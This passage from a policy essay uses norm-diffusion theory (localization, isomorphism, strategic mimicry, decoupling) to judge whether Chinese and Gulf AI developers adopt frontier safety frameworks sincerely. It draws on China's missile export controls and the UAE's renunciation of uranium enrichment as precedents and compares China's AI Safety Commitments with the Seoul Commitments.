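Humanitarian intervention, the idea that outsiders may act inside a state to stop grave abuses, did much worse. After the Asian financial crisis began in 1997, Thailand's foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, urged ASEAN to let members speak openly about one another's domestic affairs when these harmed their neighbours. His proposal, which became known as flexible engagement, was a heavily pruned version of the norm that left out coercion and sanctions and stressed financial crises, drugs and migration. His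 colleagues still saw it as an attack on the principle of non-interference, and he dropped the term in July 1998. ASEAN did create a ministerial "Troika" for regional crises, but instructed it to stay out of members' internal affairs.

| | Common security | Humanitarian intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Local norm under challenge | ZOPFAN, which some members already doubted | Non-interference, which members credited with keeping the peace among them |
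| Local proponents | An established network of think tanks | Two politicians, whom colleagues suspected of serving a Western agenda |
| Existing norms for grafting | Avoidance of military pacts, and Indonesia's doctrine of regional resilience | None |
| Expected effect on ASEAN's standing | A leading role in the wider Asia Pacific | Chinese opposition and damage to the Forum |
| Outcome | A new institution, and the end of ZOPFAN as a guide to policy | Weak instruments, with non-interference intact |

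Pitsuwan had removed most of what governments feared, but what was left still conflicted with the norm they valued most, so pruning alone was not enough.

Acharya considers several rival explanations. If US power had been decisive, flexible engagement should have done better, because it was closer to Washington's preferences and the United States had at first opposed the security forum. Economic interdependence should also have favoured flexible engagement, especially during a financial crisis. Domestic politics is a stronger explanation, since ASEAN's authoritarian governments had an obvious reason to refuse scrutiny, and cooperative security no longer involved scrutiny. Acharya answers that the norm of non-interference already incorporated this concern for regime survival, and that Thailand and the Philippines stayed with the consensus even though they favoured reform.

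His answer concedes a good deal, because if non-interference existed largely to protect governments, loyalty to the norm and self-interest predict the same decision, and two cases cannot show which one explains it. A similar problem arises with an AI company whose "local priorities" happen to match whatever burdens it least.

### Norm subsidiarity and great powers

Local actors can also create new rules. In *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011), Acharya studied those they create to protect their autonomy from dominance, neglect, violation or abuse by more powerful central actors. His main case is the 1955 Asia-Africa Conference in Bandung, Indonesia, where a group of leaders headed by India's Jawaharlal Nehru opposed Cold War alliances, particularly the US-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization.

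Norm subsidiarity is a theory about weaker states, but it can also apply to a great power in a field where that power is weak. Chen and Gao recount that early research on internet governance focused on US hegemony and treated China as marginal. China's norm of cyber sovereignty, under which each state controls its own part of the internet, fits the theory as a defence against that hegemony. The norm fits less well when Chinese officials and companies reward other countries for adopting it.

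One test of such a case is whom the rule restrains. A Chinese AI rule might count as norm subsidiarity if it limited what US companies or agencies could do inside China, since US companies wrote most of the early frontier safety frameworks. It would not count if it told smaller countries how to govern their own AI industries, even if the wording were identical. The United Arab Emirates qualifies more easily because it is a smaller power, but its size alone does not show why it wrote a rule.

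### Imitation under uncertainty, pressure or persuasion

Some adopters change a foreign model very little. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organizations in the same field grow so alike, a tendency they called isomorphism. They described three processes that produce it:

- Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those on whom an organization depends, such as a government that funds it.
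- Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty. An organization that does not know what will work copies one that seems to be succeeding.
- Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members share training and carry the same practices from one employer to the next.

These pressures can coincide. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio and Powell recall WNET, a New York public television station that lost government money under the Reagan administration. The station faced coercive pressure to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington, along with the other two kinds of pressure. An AI developer could also face all three. A foreign government might demand a safety framework before allowing chip exports, the developer might copy METR's examples because it has never written a framework, and researchers from other laboratories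 might arrive expecting to work under one.

Alastair Iain Johnston drew similar distinctions for states in *Social States* (2008), a study of China in international security institutions. He identified three micro-processes by which a group can change a new member's behaviour. In mimicking, newcomers copy the group's language and routines as a safe first response to an unfamiliar setting, before they have worked out what serves them. In social influence, they conform to win approval or avoid embarrassment, but their private views stay the same. In persuasion, they change their minds.

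Johnston's mimicking differs from strategic mimicry, which means adopting a norm's outward form for reputation, access or legitimacy without accepting its demands. A diplomat who repeats unfamiliar arms-control vocabulary because everyone else in the room uses it is not deceiving anyone, and may not yet understand the norm's demands well enough to accept or reject them.

### Governments that invite observers and cheat

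Susan Hyde's *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma* (2011) explains why some governments copy a practice in order to deceive. Hyde asked why leaders who intend to rig an election would invite foreign observers who might expose them. Governments committed to democracy first invited observers to prove that commitment, because democratic countries had begun to reward others for holding credible elections. As more governments invited observers, refusing began to look like an admission of fraud. Leaders who planned to cheat then invited observers too, and tried to cheat in ways the observers would miss.

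Election observation thus became an international norm without the campaign by norm entrepreneurs that the life cycle model predicts. By the mid-2000s, observers attended roughly four in five national elections.

A simplified calculation shows the choice facing a cheat. Suppose a government gains B if others take it for a democracy, but loses L if observers expose it, which happens with probability p. If it refuses observers, it gets nothing. It will then invite them when

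(1 − p)B > pL, or equivalently p < B/(B + L).

With B = 10 and L = 5, a cheat invites observers as long as the chance of exposure is below two thirds. If the reward doubles to 20, the limit rises to 80%. Larger rewards for looking democratic therefore lead more cheats to invite observers, which makes an invitation weaker evidence of a government's intentions.

For a frontier safety framework that no outsider audits, p is close to zero, so an insincere developer should publish one whenever the reward outweighs the effort of writing it. If so, publication alone is almost no evidence of sincerity, and a developer that doesn't publish probably expects little reward or sees a risk, such as legal exposure or criticism of a weak document.

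The different kinds of imitation would end for different reasons.

| Process | Why the actor adopts the norm | What would end it | Strategic mimicry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimetic isomorphism, or Johnston's mimicking | It does not know what else to do | Enough experience to choose for itself | No |
| Normative isomorphism | Its staff regard the practice as professional | A change in the profession's standards | No |
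| Coercive isomorphism | It depends on someone who expects it | The end of that dependence | Yes, if it rejects the norm's demands |
| Social influence | It wants approval or fears shame | An audience that stops caring | Yes, as long as its private view is unchanged |
| Hyde's false signal | It wants a reward meant for sincere adopters | Loss of the reward, or reliable detection | Yes |
| Persuasion | It has come to accept the norm | A change of mind | No |

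A developer that copies a safety framework out of uncertainty can produce the same document as one that copies to deceive, so the useful evidence is how the company behaves beyond the text. An uncertain developer tends to copy indiscriminately, including passages that make little sense for its own products. It asks for help with the tests and revises the document as it learns. A deceptive developer already understands what the framework requires, puts its effort into the parts that outsiders read, and keeps outsiders away from the rest. A company that starts out confused may still deceive later, because learning how the tests work also shows it which ones it could fake.

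A reward alone does not distinguish strategic mimicry from localization either. Southeast Asian kings borrowed Hindu ideas to strengthen their own rule, and ASEAN gained prestige from its Forum. But these borrowers also put the ideas to use at home, whereas a strategic mimic uses a norm only to impress others.

### When policy and practice separate

A policy can have little effect on practice even if nobody intended to deceive. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organizations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because society considers them proper, whether or not they improve the work. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources. But the official rules often suit the daily work badly, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organizations protect themselves by decoupling the formal structure from the work. They keep goals vague, leave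 decisions to professionals and treat inspection as a formality. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders struggle to judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than they can prove that a school taught its graduates nothing. Safety work at an AI company is also hard to judge, because its main product is the absence of a disaster. Releases are easier to observe. If a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold and sells it the next day without the promised safeguards, anyone can see that the company has broken its promise.

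Decoupling is poor evidence of bad faith. Meyer and Rowan describe organizations that run on a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which staff and outsiders avoid looking too closely. A developer may have adopted its framework sincerely and let it lapse under commercial pressure, while managers assume that the safety team is handling it.

An organization can handle the conflict without decoupling by promising reform. Meyer and Rowan consider this only a partial solution, because promising a proper structure later undermines the current one. A company that signed the Seoul Commitments and still only promises a framework is in this position.

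### How much an adopter can prune

Acharya says pruning must not compromise a norm's "core attributes", but he gives no general method for identifying them. Dividing a norm into a problem, a value and a behaviour can help, as Chen and Gao do following Carla Winston's work on norm structure. For capability-threshold frameworks, the problem is that a model could help someone cause severe harm. The value is that preventing this harm takes priority over releasing the model on time. The behaviour is to test for the dangerous capability, and to add safeguards or stop once the model has it.

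Suppose a developer adopts such a framework but deletes the duty to stop development. If the developer still cannot release a model above the threshold until safeguards are ready, the norm survives in a weaker form, because the company may have to delay a release. Development can continue in the meantime, so the framework offers less protection against theft of the model or accidents inside the company.

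But if the developer promises only to "consider" safeguards, a test result no longer limits what it can do. The developer has pruned the value along with the behaviour, since a release can go ahead even when it conflicts with that value. This leaves a different norm, one of testing and disclosure. The developer may report the information faithfully, and outsiders may find it useful.

Changing the list of dangers can be less serious, because a company that tests for the risk of financial fraud instead of biological weapons may still refuse to release a model that fails.

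Several of the twelve policies that METR compared lack a condition for halting. A researcher who calls a foreign framework hollow because it lacks one must say the same of the original American frameworks that also lack it.

ASEAN's version of common security is harder to classify. Acharya judges whether a norm has been accepted by the institutional change it produces, and he counts this case as a success because ASEAN took on security cooperation as a new task and a new institution followed. A stricter reader could reply that ASEAN kept the meetings but dropped the core of the European model, its binding obligations and inspections.

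### Can localization describe any outcome?

This disagreement points to a general objection that an analyst can make the theory fit almost any outcome by deciding afterwards which attributes were core and which local norms were strong. The analyst can call it localization if the adopter changed the norm, say the norm offered too little scope for localization if the adopter refused it, and say the norm must already have suited local beliefs if the adopter accepted nearly all of it.

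Acharya writes that a strong local norm makes localization more likely than wholesale acceptance, but he also attributes the failure of flexible engagement to the strength of the non-interference norm. Both claims may be true. Together, they mean that we cannot tell from a local norm's strength alone whether a group will adapt a foreign norm or reject it.

Researchers can answer the objection to the theory by stating in advance which parts of a foreign norm the adopter will keep and which it will drop. They would first rank the adopter's existing norms, using laws, speeches and disputes from before the foreign norm arrived, and then compare each component of the foreign norm with that ranking. The theory predicts that components that conflict with a high-ranking local norm will disappear, while those that support one will survive and affect real decisions. It also predicts that the adopter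 will reject the whole foreign norm if the conflict involves its core.

For ASEAN in 1990, this method would have ranked non-interference highest and ZOPFAN much lower, because ASEAN's members already disagreed about ZOPFAN. It would have predicted that ASEAN would accept an inclusive forum but drop intrusive inspections and the link to domestic politics, which is what happened. Acharya assembled the evidence afterwards, so the case illustrates the method but does not test it.

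In a country where a state agency has long licensed dangerous products and companies rarely set their own limits in public, localization predicts that a developer will keep the capability tests, send the results to the agency, and drop the promise to stop on its own initiative. If the developer instead publishes a close copy of an American framework for foreign readers, and neither it nor the agency uses the tests, the prediction has failed and strategic mimicry is more likely. If the developer follows its own rule and cancels a profitable release that the agency has approved, internalization is the better explanation.

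## What each account predicts, tested on two earlier adoptions

Internalization, strategic mimicry and localization predict different behavior when a commitment starts to require sacrifices, when the reward for it ends, when nobody is monitoring the adopter, and when the actors who started the norm loosen it. The risks the adopter chooses to address and its domestic law also help distinguish the three accounts, but less so.

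| | Internalization | Strategic mimicry | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance is costly | The adopter complies and accepts the loss | It finds an exception or quietly breaks the rule | It complies if the rule also serves a domestic priority |
| The outside reward ends | Nothing changes | Compliance lapses | Compliance continues where domestic institutions use the rule |
| Nobody is watching | It behaves as it does in public | Its conduct departs from the text | It complies on domestic priorities and neglects the rest |
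| The originators weaken the norm | It keeps its own version and may criticize them | It weakens its version too, or stops mentioning it | It carries on with its own priorities |
| Which risks stay in | The original list, including items that are awkward at home | Whatever foreign readers look for | Those that fit strong local norms, plus some local additions |
| Domestic law | Binding rules follow, with someone able to enforce them | No law, or one timed to please outsiders and rarely enforced | Binding rules follow through existing agencies |

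Costly compliance is the best evidence against mimicry, but it does little to distinguish internalization from localization unless the norm and the adopter's domestic priorities call for different actions. Suppose a Chinese developer holds back a model because it might produce content that Chinese regulators prohibit. The company has given up revenue, but for a reason unrelated to American safety frameworks. Its restraint is little evidence of how it would treat a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

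Evidence about unobserved conduct usually emerges years later, through defectors, court records or foreign intelligence, and whoever releases it may have an interest in what it shows.

The originators' own retreat is also harder to interpret than the table suggests. An adopter that also retreats may have been a mimic all along, or its compliance may have been Checkel's type I socialization, in which it sincerely played a role that has now changed.

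### What a published document can show

A published framework gives direct evidence on only one row of the table, the choice of risks, and that evidence is ambiguous. If a framework has no chapter on models that escape human control, the company may have left the subject out because it conflicts with a local view of where the danger lies, because the company guessed that foreign readers would not check, or because nobody on its staff knew how to test for that risk.

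The rest of the text is even weaker evidence of sincerity. Anyone can copy METR's example frameworks, so a developer with no intention of testing can publish a document as thorough as Anthropic's. A sincere developer may publish a vaguer one because its lawyers worry about specific promises. Preambles about responsibility aren't good evidence either, since a mimic has more reason than anyone to claim conviction.

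### How far an observation should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence. The probability of an account A after observing evidence E is

P(A | E) = P(E | A) × P(A) / P(E),

where P(E) is the sum of P(E | A) × P(A) over all three accounts. An observation therefore matters only to the extent that it is more likely under one account than under another.

An imaginary developer signs a pledge to test its models against capability thresholds but publishes no test results. A year later, its tests show that a new model has crossed a threshold, and the developer delays a profitable release for six months to build safeguards. Each account starts with a prior probability of one third. The likelihoods in this table are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

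| | Internalization | Strategic mimicry | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a pledge without published results | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability after the pledge | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of the costly delay | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Probability after the delay | 40% | 20% | 40% |

Localization gets an intermediate 0.4 for the pledge because a localizing developer might send its results to a domestic regulator instead of publishing them. If all three kinds of developer were equally likely to sign, the whole change in probabilities would come from the missing results, not the signature.

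The pledge without results shifts the odds between mimicry and internalization from even to 3 to 1 for mimicry. The delay is six times as likely under internalization as under mimicry, so it shifts the odds to 2 to 1 for internalization. Internalization and localization end up equally likely, because the delay favours internalization by the same factor as the missing results favoured localization.

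The result depends on how much the developer actually gave up by holding back. Suppose it also lacked the computing power to serve the model to customers, so that it would have announced a safety delay with probability 0.3 even if it were only mimicking. Mimicry then remains the most probable account at 43%, with the other two at 29% each. An analyst would need to know what the developer lost by a delay before treating it as strong evidence.

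### Chinese missile export controls

China's record on missile exports is long enough to cover most of the rows. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement that the G7 governments announced in 1987. Its members restrict exports of missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres, a threshold meant to capture missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon. China was not a member, but from the early 1990s the United States tried to make it follow the same restrictions.

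| Date | What happened | What China gained or lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–1992 | Washington found that China had supplied missile components to Pakistan. China promised to observe the MTCR's guidelines | US sanctions, then their removal |
| 1993–1994 | Washington made a second finding about Pakistan. China promised not to export surface-to-surface missiles covered by the regime | New US sanctions, then their removal |
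| November 2000 | China promised not to help other states develop nuclear-capable ballistic missiles, and to publish export controls | Renewed processing of US satellite launches on Chinese rockets, and no sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran |
| September 2001 | Washington found that a Chinese company had transferred technology to Pakistan | Sanctions that blocked satellite exports |
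| August 2002 | China published its controls | A smoother approach to a presidential summit in October |
| 2004 | China applied to join the MTCR | No invitation |

The early disputes concerned the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. Both US findings involved components in the less sensitive of the Missile Technology Control Regime's (MTCR) two categories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. These transfers broke Chinese pledges and US laws but no treaty, since the MTCR isn't one. China denied breaking its pledges.

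Wolfsthal (1994), in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation*, remarked that history had repeated itself when Washington agreed to lift sanctions for a second time. The 1994 promise went further than its predecessor in one respect, because China agreed to apply the concept of "inherent capability", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*. Under this concept, a missile that falls just short of 300 kilometres with a heavy warhead is still covered if it could reach that range with a 500-kilogram one, so an exporter can no longer avoid the rule by quoting the range with a heavier load.

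Strategic mimicry best predicts this record up to 2001. China made its promises when Washington had something to offer, and the terms were sometimes explicit. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) describes how the Clinton administration announced its concessions immediately after the November pledge. Less than ten months later, the United States imposed sanctions over a new transfer to Pakistan (Congressional Research Service, 2003). This is weaker evidence for mimicry than it appears, because a Chinese company made the transfer. Beijing had not yet published the controls it had promised, so it may have lacked the means to stop a company, the will to do so, or both.

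The 2002 regulations are harder for mimicry to explain. Their timing fits, since Beijing published them while preparing for President Jiang Zemin's visit to President Bush's ranch. But they set up a working licensing procedure, which a government that wanted only publicity before a summit would probably not need. The text, reproduced in China Daily's *Regulations on Export Control of Missiles and Missile-related Items and Technologies* (2015), requires exporters to submit the contract, technical specifications, end-user and end-use certificates, and documents of guarantee.

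China never gained membership of the MTCR. If its export controls had existed only to earn membership, they should have weakened after 2004. Instead, China tightened its law. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, describes stronger criminal and administrative penalties for illegal trade, including the possible loss of an operator's licence. In 2021 the state-run newspaper Global Times, as quoted in the blog post *China and the MTCR* (2021), still reported that China had used the MTCR's guidelines and annex to write its own regulations and control list. That is an official claim about the text of the rules, not evidence of enforcement. The threat of US sanctions also continued, so China was never free of outside pressure.

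China's choice of risks gives localization only modest support. The 2000 pledge used the MTCR's own figures for payload and range, as Gordon (2002) notes in *China Issues Missile Export Controls*, but applied them only to ballistic missiles, while the regime also covers cruise missiles and drones. A chronology by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, records that in March 2010 China opened a factory in Iran to produce an anti-ship missile with a range of about 170 kilometres. The wording of the 2000 pledge allowed this, although the factory armed one of the countries that most worried Washington. The 2002 rules were closer to the MTCR's. A UK government research paper describes them as reportedly "roughly parallel", so there is little local reconstruction for localization to explain.

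Scholars disagree about why Chinese policy changed. In *Reluctant restraint* (2007), Evan Medeiros follows Chinese nonproliferation policy from 1980 to 2004 and treats American diplomacy as a major cause. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of the book, he credits that diplomacy with both China's gradual recognition of the dangers of proliferation and the change in its behaviour. His explanation therefore combines pressure with learning. Medeiros also devotes a chapter to the "negative feedback" of US missile defence on Chinese policy. Internalized restraint should not be conditional, so it should not weaken because of a dispute over another weapon.

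Johnston gives more weight to socialization. In *Social States* he examined decisions that brought China little material reward, such as signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, which limited its nuclear modernization. He attributed that decision largely to concern for China's image. According to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, the treaty was one of three that China signed in the 1990s after criticizing them for years. In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China* (2021), Johnston also disputes the common view in Washington that engagement failed to change Chinese preferences towards international norms.

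On missile exports, Medeiros's explanation is more convincing because China's commitments followed American offers and penalties so closely. Johnston's mechanisms work only in a group whose members meet often and care about one another's approval, and on missiles China had only talks with a group that would not admit it. His explanation may still be right about the test ban, since a government can accept one norm because it values its standing and another because it wants satellite contracts.

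Strategic mimicry thus did best on the first decade but badly on the later period, when the controls became law and survived the failed application. An analyst using only the record up to 2001 would have expected the controls to disappear. The later record looks more like the spiral model's prescriptive status, in which a government has written the norm into law but does not reliably obey it.

### The Emirati renunciation of uranium enrichment

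The equipment that enriches uranium for power reactors can also produce material for a bomb. In a 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which is the other way to make bomb material. Such agreements are called 123 agreements after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs them, and American companies need one before they can sell certain nuclear materials and technologies abroad. The UAE also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors wider access than the standard rules do. US officials and legislators came to call this combination the "gold standard".

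The UAE's reward was a nuclear power industry. A South Korean company built its Barakah plant using technology of American origin, so the project needed US consent. *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"* (Lovering, 2026) describes US nuclear exports in general as an "elementary bargain" of superior technology in return for strict security standards and safeguards. Prestige mattered too. Nour Eid, a researcher on nuclear programmes in the Middle East, told DW that the UAE cared more about being the first Arab nation with nuclear power than about any military use.

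The Emirati government renounced enrichment in a policy paper of April 2008, before the agreement. Soon after the agreement, a federal decree of October 2009 went further and made the ban law; it prohibits enrichment and reprocessing plants on Emirati soil. But the UAE also obtained a clause about its neighbours. In Eid's paraphrase, the UAE may renegotiate its terms if another country in the region receives a more flexible agreement. This is a right to reopen talks, so the UAE would still need American consent to change the text, and it would also have to amend its own law.

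Strategic mimicry predicts this case poorly, because the UAE complied with the norm and let inspectors check. Under the Additional Protocol, the IAEA can visit sites where a government has declared no nuclear material. This raises the chance of exposure, which in Hyde's account deters cheating. The UAE's acceptance of the protocol was therefore more informative than an unaudited safety framework can be.

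The UAE has given up little by complying, however, which weakens the case for internalization. It had no enrichment plant to close, and Barakah's four reactors would hardly justify building one. The UAE had an early opportunity to back out in 2015, when Iran's agreement with the United States and other powers let Iran keep enriching uranium. CBS News' *After Iran nuke deal, another country shows new interest in uranium* reported Emirati interest in regaining the same right. The head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration told a House subcommittee that he knew of no request to drop the restriction, and the UAE stayed within its agreement.

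A harder test began in November 2025, when the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a declaration that they had completed negotiations on their own nuclear agreement (Congressional Research Service, *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, 2026). Their energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026, and the Trump administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. It requires less of Saudi Arabia on almost every point than Washington had asked of the UAE.

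| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible up to 5% after a two-year joint study, and just under 20% after another |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Only with US approval |
| Additional Protocol | Accepted | Not required |
| Short-notice inspections beyond the standard rules | At any site the Protocol covers | Only at sites used for cooperation with the United States |

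The enrichment figures come from FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026). FDD, a Washington research institute, wants Congress to block the deal. It notes that 5% is less modest than it looks, since reaching 3 to 5% takes most of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the United States has never before supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement.

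The norm's originators have therefore weakened it. As a senator, Marco Rubio co-wrote a bill that would have held Saudi Arabia to the gold standard, but as secretary of state he signed the memorandum sent to Congress with the agreement (Arms Control Association, 2026). James Risch, the Republican chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said after the November announcement that any agreement must meet the gold standard (Arms Control Association, *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*). By July, he was saying that the deal would benefit both countries (Cyprus Mail, *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, 2026). The administration still claimed to uphold the highest standards of nonproliferation, which it would have had no need to do if it thought the norm no longer mattered.

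By late 2026 there was little sign that the UAE had responded. An Israeli news article, Kikar HaShabbat's *טראמפ בצרות* (2026), claims, citing the New York Times, that Abu Dhabi has demanded to reopen its agreement. But it ends by asking whether Abu Dhabi will use its right to renegotiate, so it is poor evidence of a formal demand. FDD (2026) says only that the UAE retains the right to revisit its terms. Semafor's *US nuclear firm aims to get UAE plans back on track* reports that an Emirati company signed an agreement with a US reactor start-up in February 2026, so American nuclear technology is still a reward worth protecting.

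The UAE may also be waiting for the Saudi deal to take effect. President Trump said in July that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, although the agreement contains no such condition. In early December, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month but warned that the incoming Congress could obstruct it.

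Localization fits this record best, though only narrowly. The UAE accepted the norm's content unchanged but made its acceptance conditional on regional parity, which served its own priorities of electricity, prestige and equal treatment with its neighbours. Internalization predicts the same conduct so far, but it doesn't explain why the UAE negotiated the parity clause. A UAE request for Saudi terms would strengthen the case for localization, while a public refusal to ask for them would favour internalization.

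A simpler explanation is that the UAE agreed to give up a right it did not need in exchange for technology it wanted. It has kept its side of the agreement. None of the three accounts describes an open exchange that both sides honour, but a Gulf developer that adopted a safety framework to obtain American chips and then followed it would be a good example of one.

### Why two precedents are weak evidence about AI

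Two cases provide very little evidence of how often each account is right. Suppose a researcher starts by treating every possible share of adoptions that begin as strategic mimicry, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After counting one such case out of two, the researcher's 95% range for the true share would still run from about 9% to 91%. That range also assumes random sampling, but the Chinese and Emirati cases are well documented largely because Washington cared enough to negotiate, investigate and publish, which probably exaggerates the influence of American rewards. Anyone who scores the cases today also knows how they turned out, which may bias the scoring.

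Missiles and centrifuges are easier to monitor than AI models. Both sides could calculate whether a missile can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, even when they disagreed about a particular shipment, but OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. An enrichment plant also needs a building and specialized machinery, whereas a developer can copy a model's weights without leaving anything for an inspector to find.

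The commitments also differ in what they require each party to give up. China gave up sales of one kind of weapon, and the UAE gave up a plant it had never built. A capability threshold can delay an AI company's main product while competitors release theirs, so the company has more reason to cheat or withdraw than either government had. It may also have less power to resist outside pressure, because its own government can forbid a release or demand one.

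The precedents are more useful as a warning against judging too early. China published its missile controls about ten years after its first pledge, and for most of that period the evidence favoured mimicry. Capability-threshold frameworks date only from 2023. A Chinese or Gulf developer may have no binding rules in 2026, as mimicry predicts, but China also had no published missile controls three years after its first pledge.

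## Chinese developers' AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge called the AI Safety Commitments. Until then, Zhipu had been the only Chinese company to make a comparable promise, in Seoul. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted the new pledge and issued it through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat it runs.

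The signatories listed in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) include Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, and both joined the Seoul Commitments in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). Moonshot and StepFun, two start-ups that also develop leading models, are not on the list.

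Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the creators of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Some of the seventeen companies that signed the domestic commitments seven months later had therefore probably passed up the chance to sign the international ones.

### What the drafters kept, changed and left out

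The Chinese pledge has six commitments, several of which closely resemble passages in Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | Chinese pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Appoint a safety leader and a specialized team | Kept, and more specific |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for severe and novel threats | Red-teaming by specialists before each release or update | Kept, without the severe threats or outside testers |
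| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risk would be intolerable | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Replaced by a vaguer term |
| Excessive risk | Continue only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and otherwise stop | Set out processes for identifying and mitigating risk | Duty to stop left out |
| Safety framework | Publish one by the French summit | No equivalent | Left out |
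| Model information | Report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses | Report capabilities, suitable fields, limitations and potential risks | Kept almost intact |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and infrastructure, and plan for incidents | Changed and expanded |
| Open-source release | No specific commitment | Adopt appropriate safety measures | Added |
| AI-generated content | Help users recognize it | No equivalent | Left out |

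The promise to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines" comes closest to a threshold. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit practical needs". A baseline is usually a minimum standard that every product must meet, whereas a Seoul threshold marks a danger so severe that a company must reduce it before continuing. A company could write a baseline that worked like a threshold, for example by ruling out any model that helps novices make pathogens. But signatories need not publish their baselines, and no clause sets out what they must do if a model falls short, so a company could release it anyway without clearly breaking the pledge.

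CAICT's later advice to companies suggests that it had more ordinary risks in mind. Its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026) uses Alibaba as the example of a company setting red lines, and Alibaba's compliance points cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, the report uses an American example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. CAICT knows the framework only roughly, since it attributes the first version's limit on deployment to the second.

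The Chinese commitments keep red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its failures, but give it a different aim. Singer writes that companies in both pledges promise to use it to look for severe threats, but the Chinese text doesn't mention severe threats. In testing large models, signatories give priority to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Such tests would help a hospital avoid a medical chatbot whose wrong advice could kill a patient, but they would not necessarily detect a model that gives accurate help to someone planning an attack.

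Some omissions matter less. Chinese regulation already requires labels on AI-generated content, as the Future of Life Institute notes, so a voluntary promise to label would have added little. The commitments also omit Seoul's clauses on consulting home governments and sharing information with them, which a pledge run by a ministry's think tank hardly needs.

The additions suit the signatories' businesses. Companies promise to detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data and run regular penetration tests, in which security staff try to break into the company's systems. The clause on open-source releases covers a practice central to several Chinese developers, and AGORA's copy of the Seoul text has no equivalent.

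### The 2025 revision and the companies' reports

CAICT and partners including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory released a revised version of the AI Safety Commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The first five commitments stayed the same, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). A seventh commits signatories to international dialogue and sharing good practice.

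The drafters rewrote the sixth commitment, on frontier research, so that companies now promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "high-risk scenarios". The text does not specify these scenarios. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, publicly warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the vagueness was not due to ignorance. The drafters also removed the reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. The new text therefore covers misuse better but no longer mentions loss of control, and it still contains no thresholds or duty to stop.

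The two language versions of the preamble seem to address different readers. In the English text reproduced by Secrss (2025), voluntary commitments help to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese refers only to the trust of society. The difference suggests that CAICT wanted foreigners to notice the pledge, although a translator may just have chosen a grander phrase.

Five more companies had joined by then, bringing the total to 22, and CAICT still gave that figure in January 2026. The newcomers were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network-equipment maker ZTE, and two security companies, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is among China's leading developers of large models, and two companies that are, Moonshot and StepFun, still had not signed. That month, however, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign experts calling for red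 lines on AI behaviour.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek withdrew, because the institutes launched the revised text in their own names and listed no company signatories. Concordia AI says the five newcomers joined the original group of seventeen, which includes DeepSeek.

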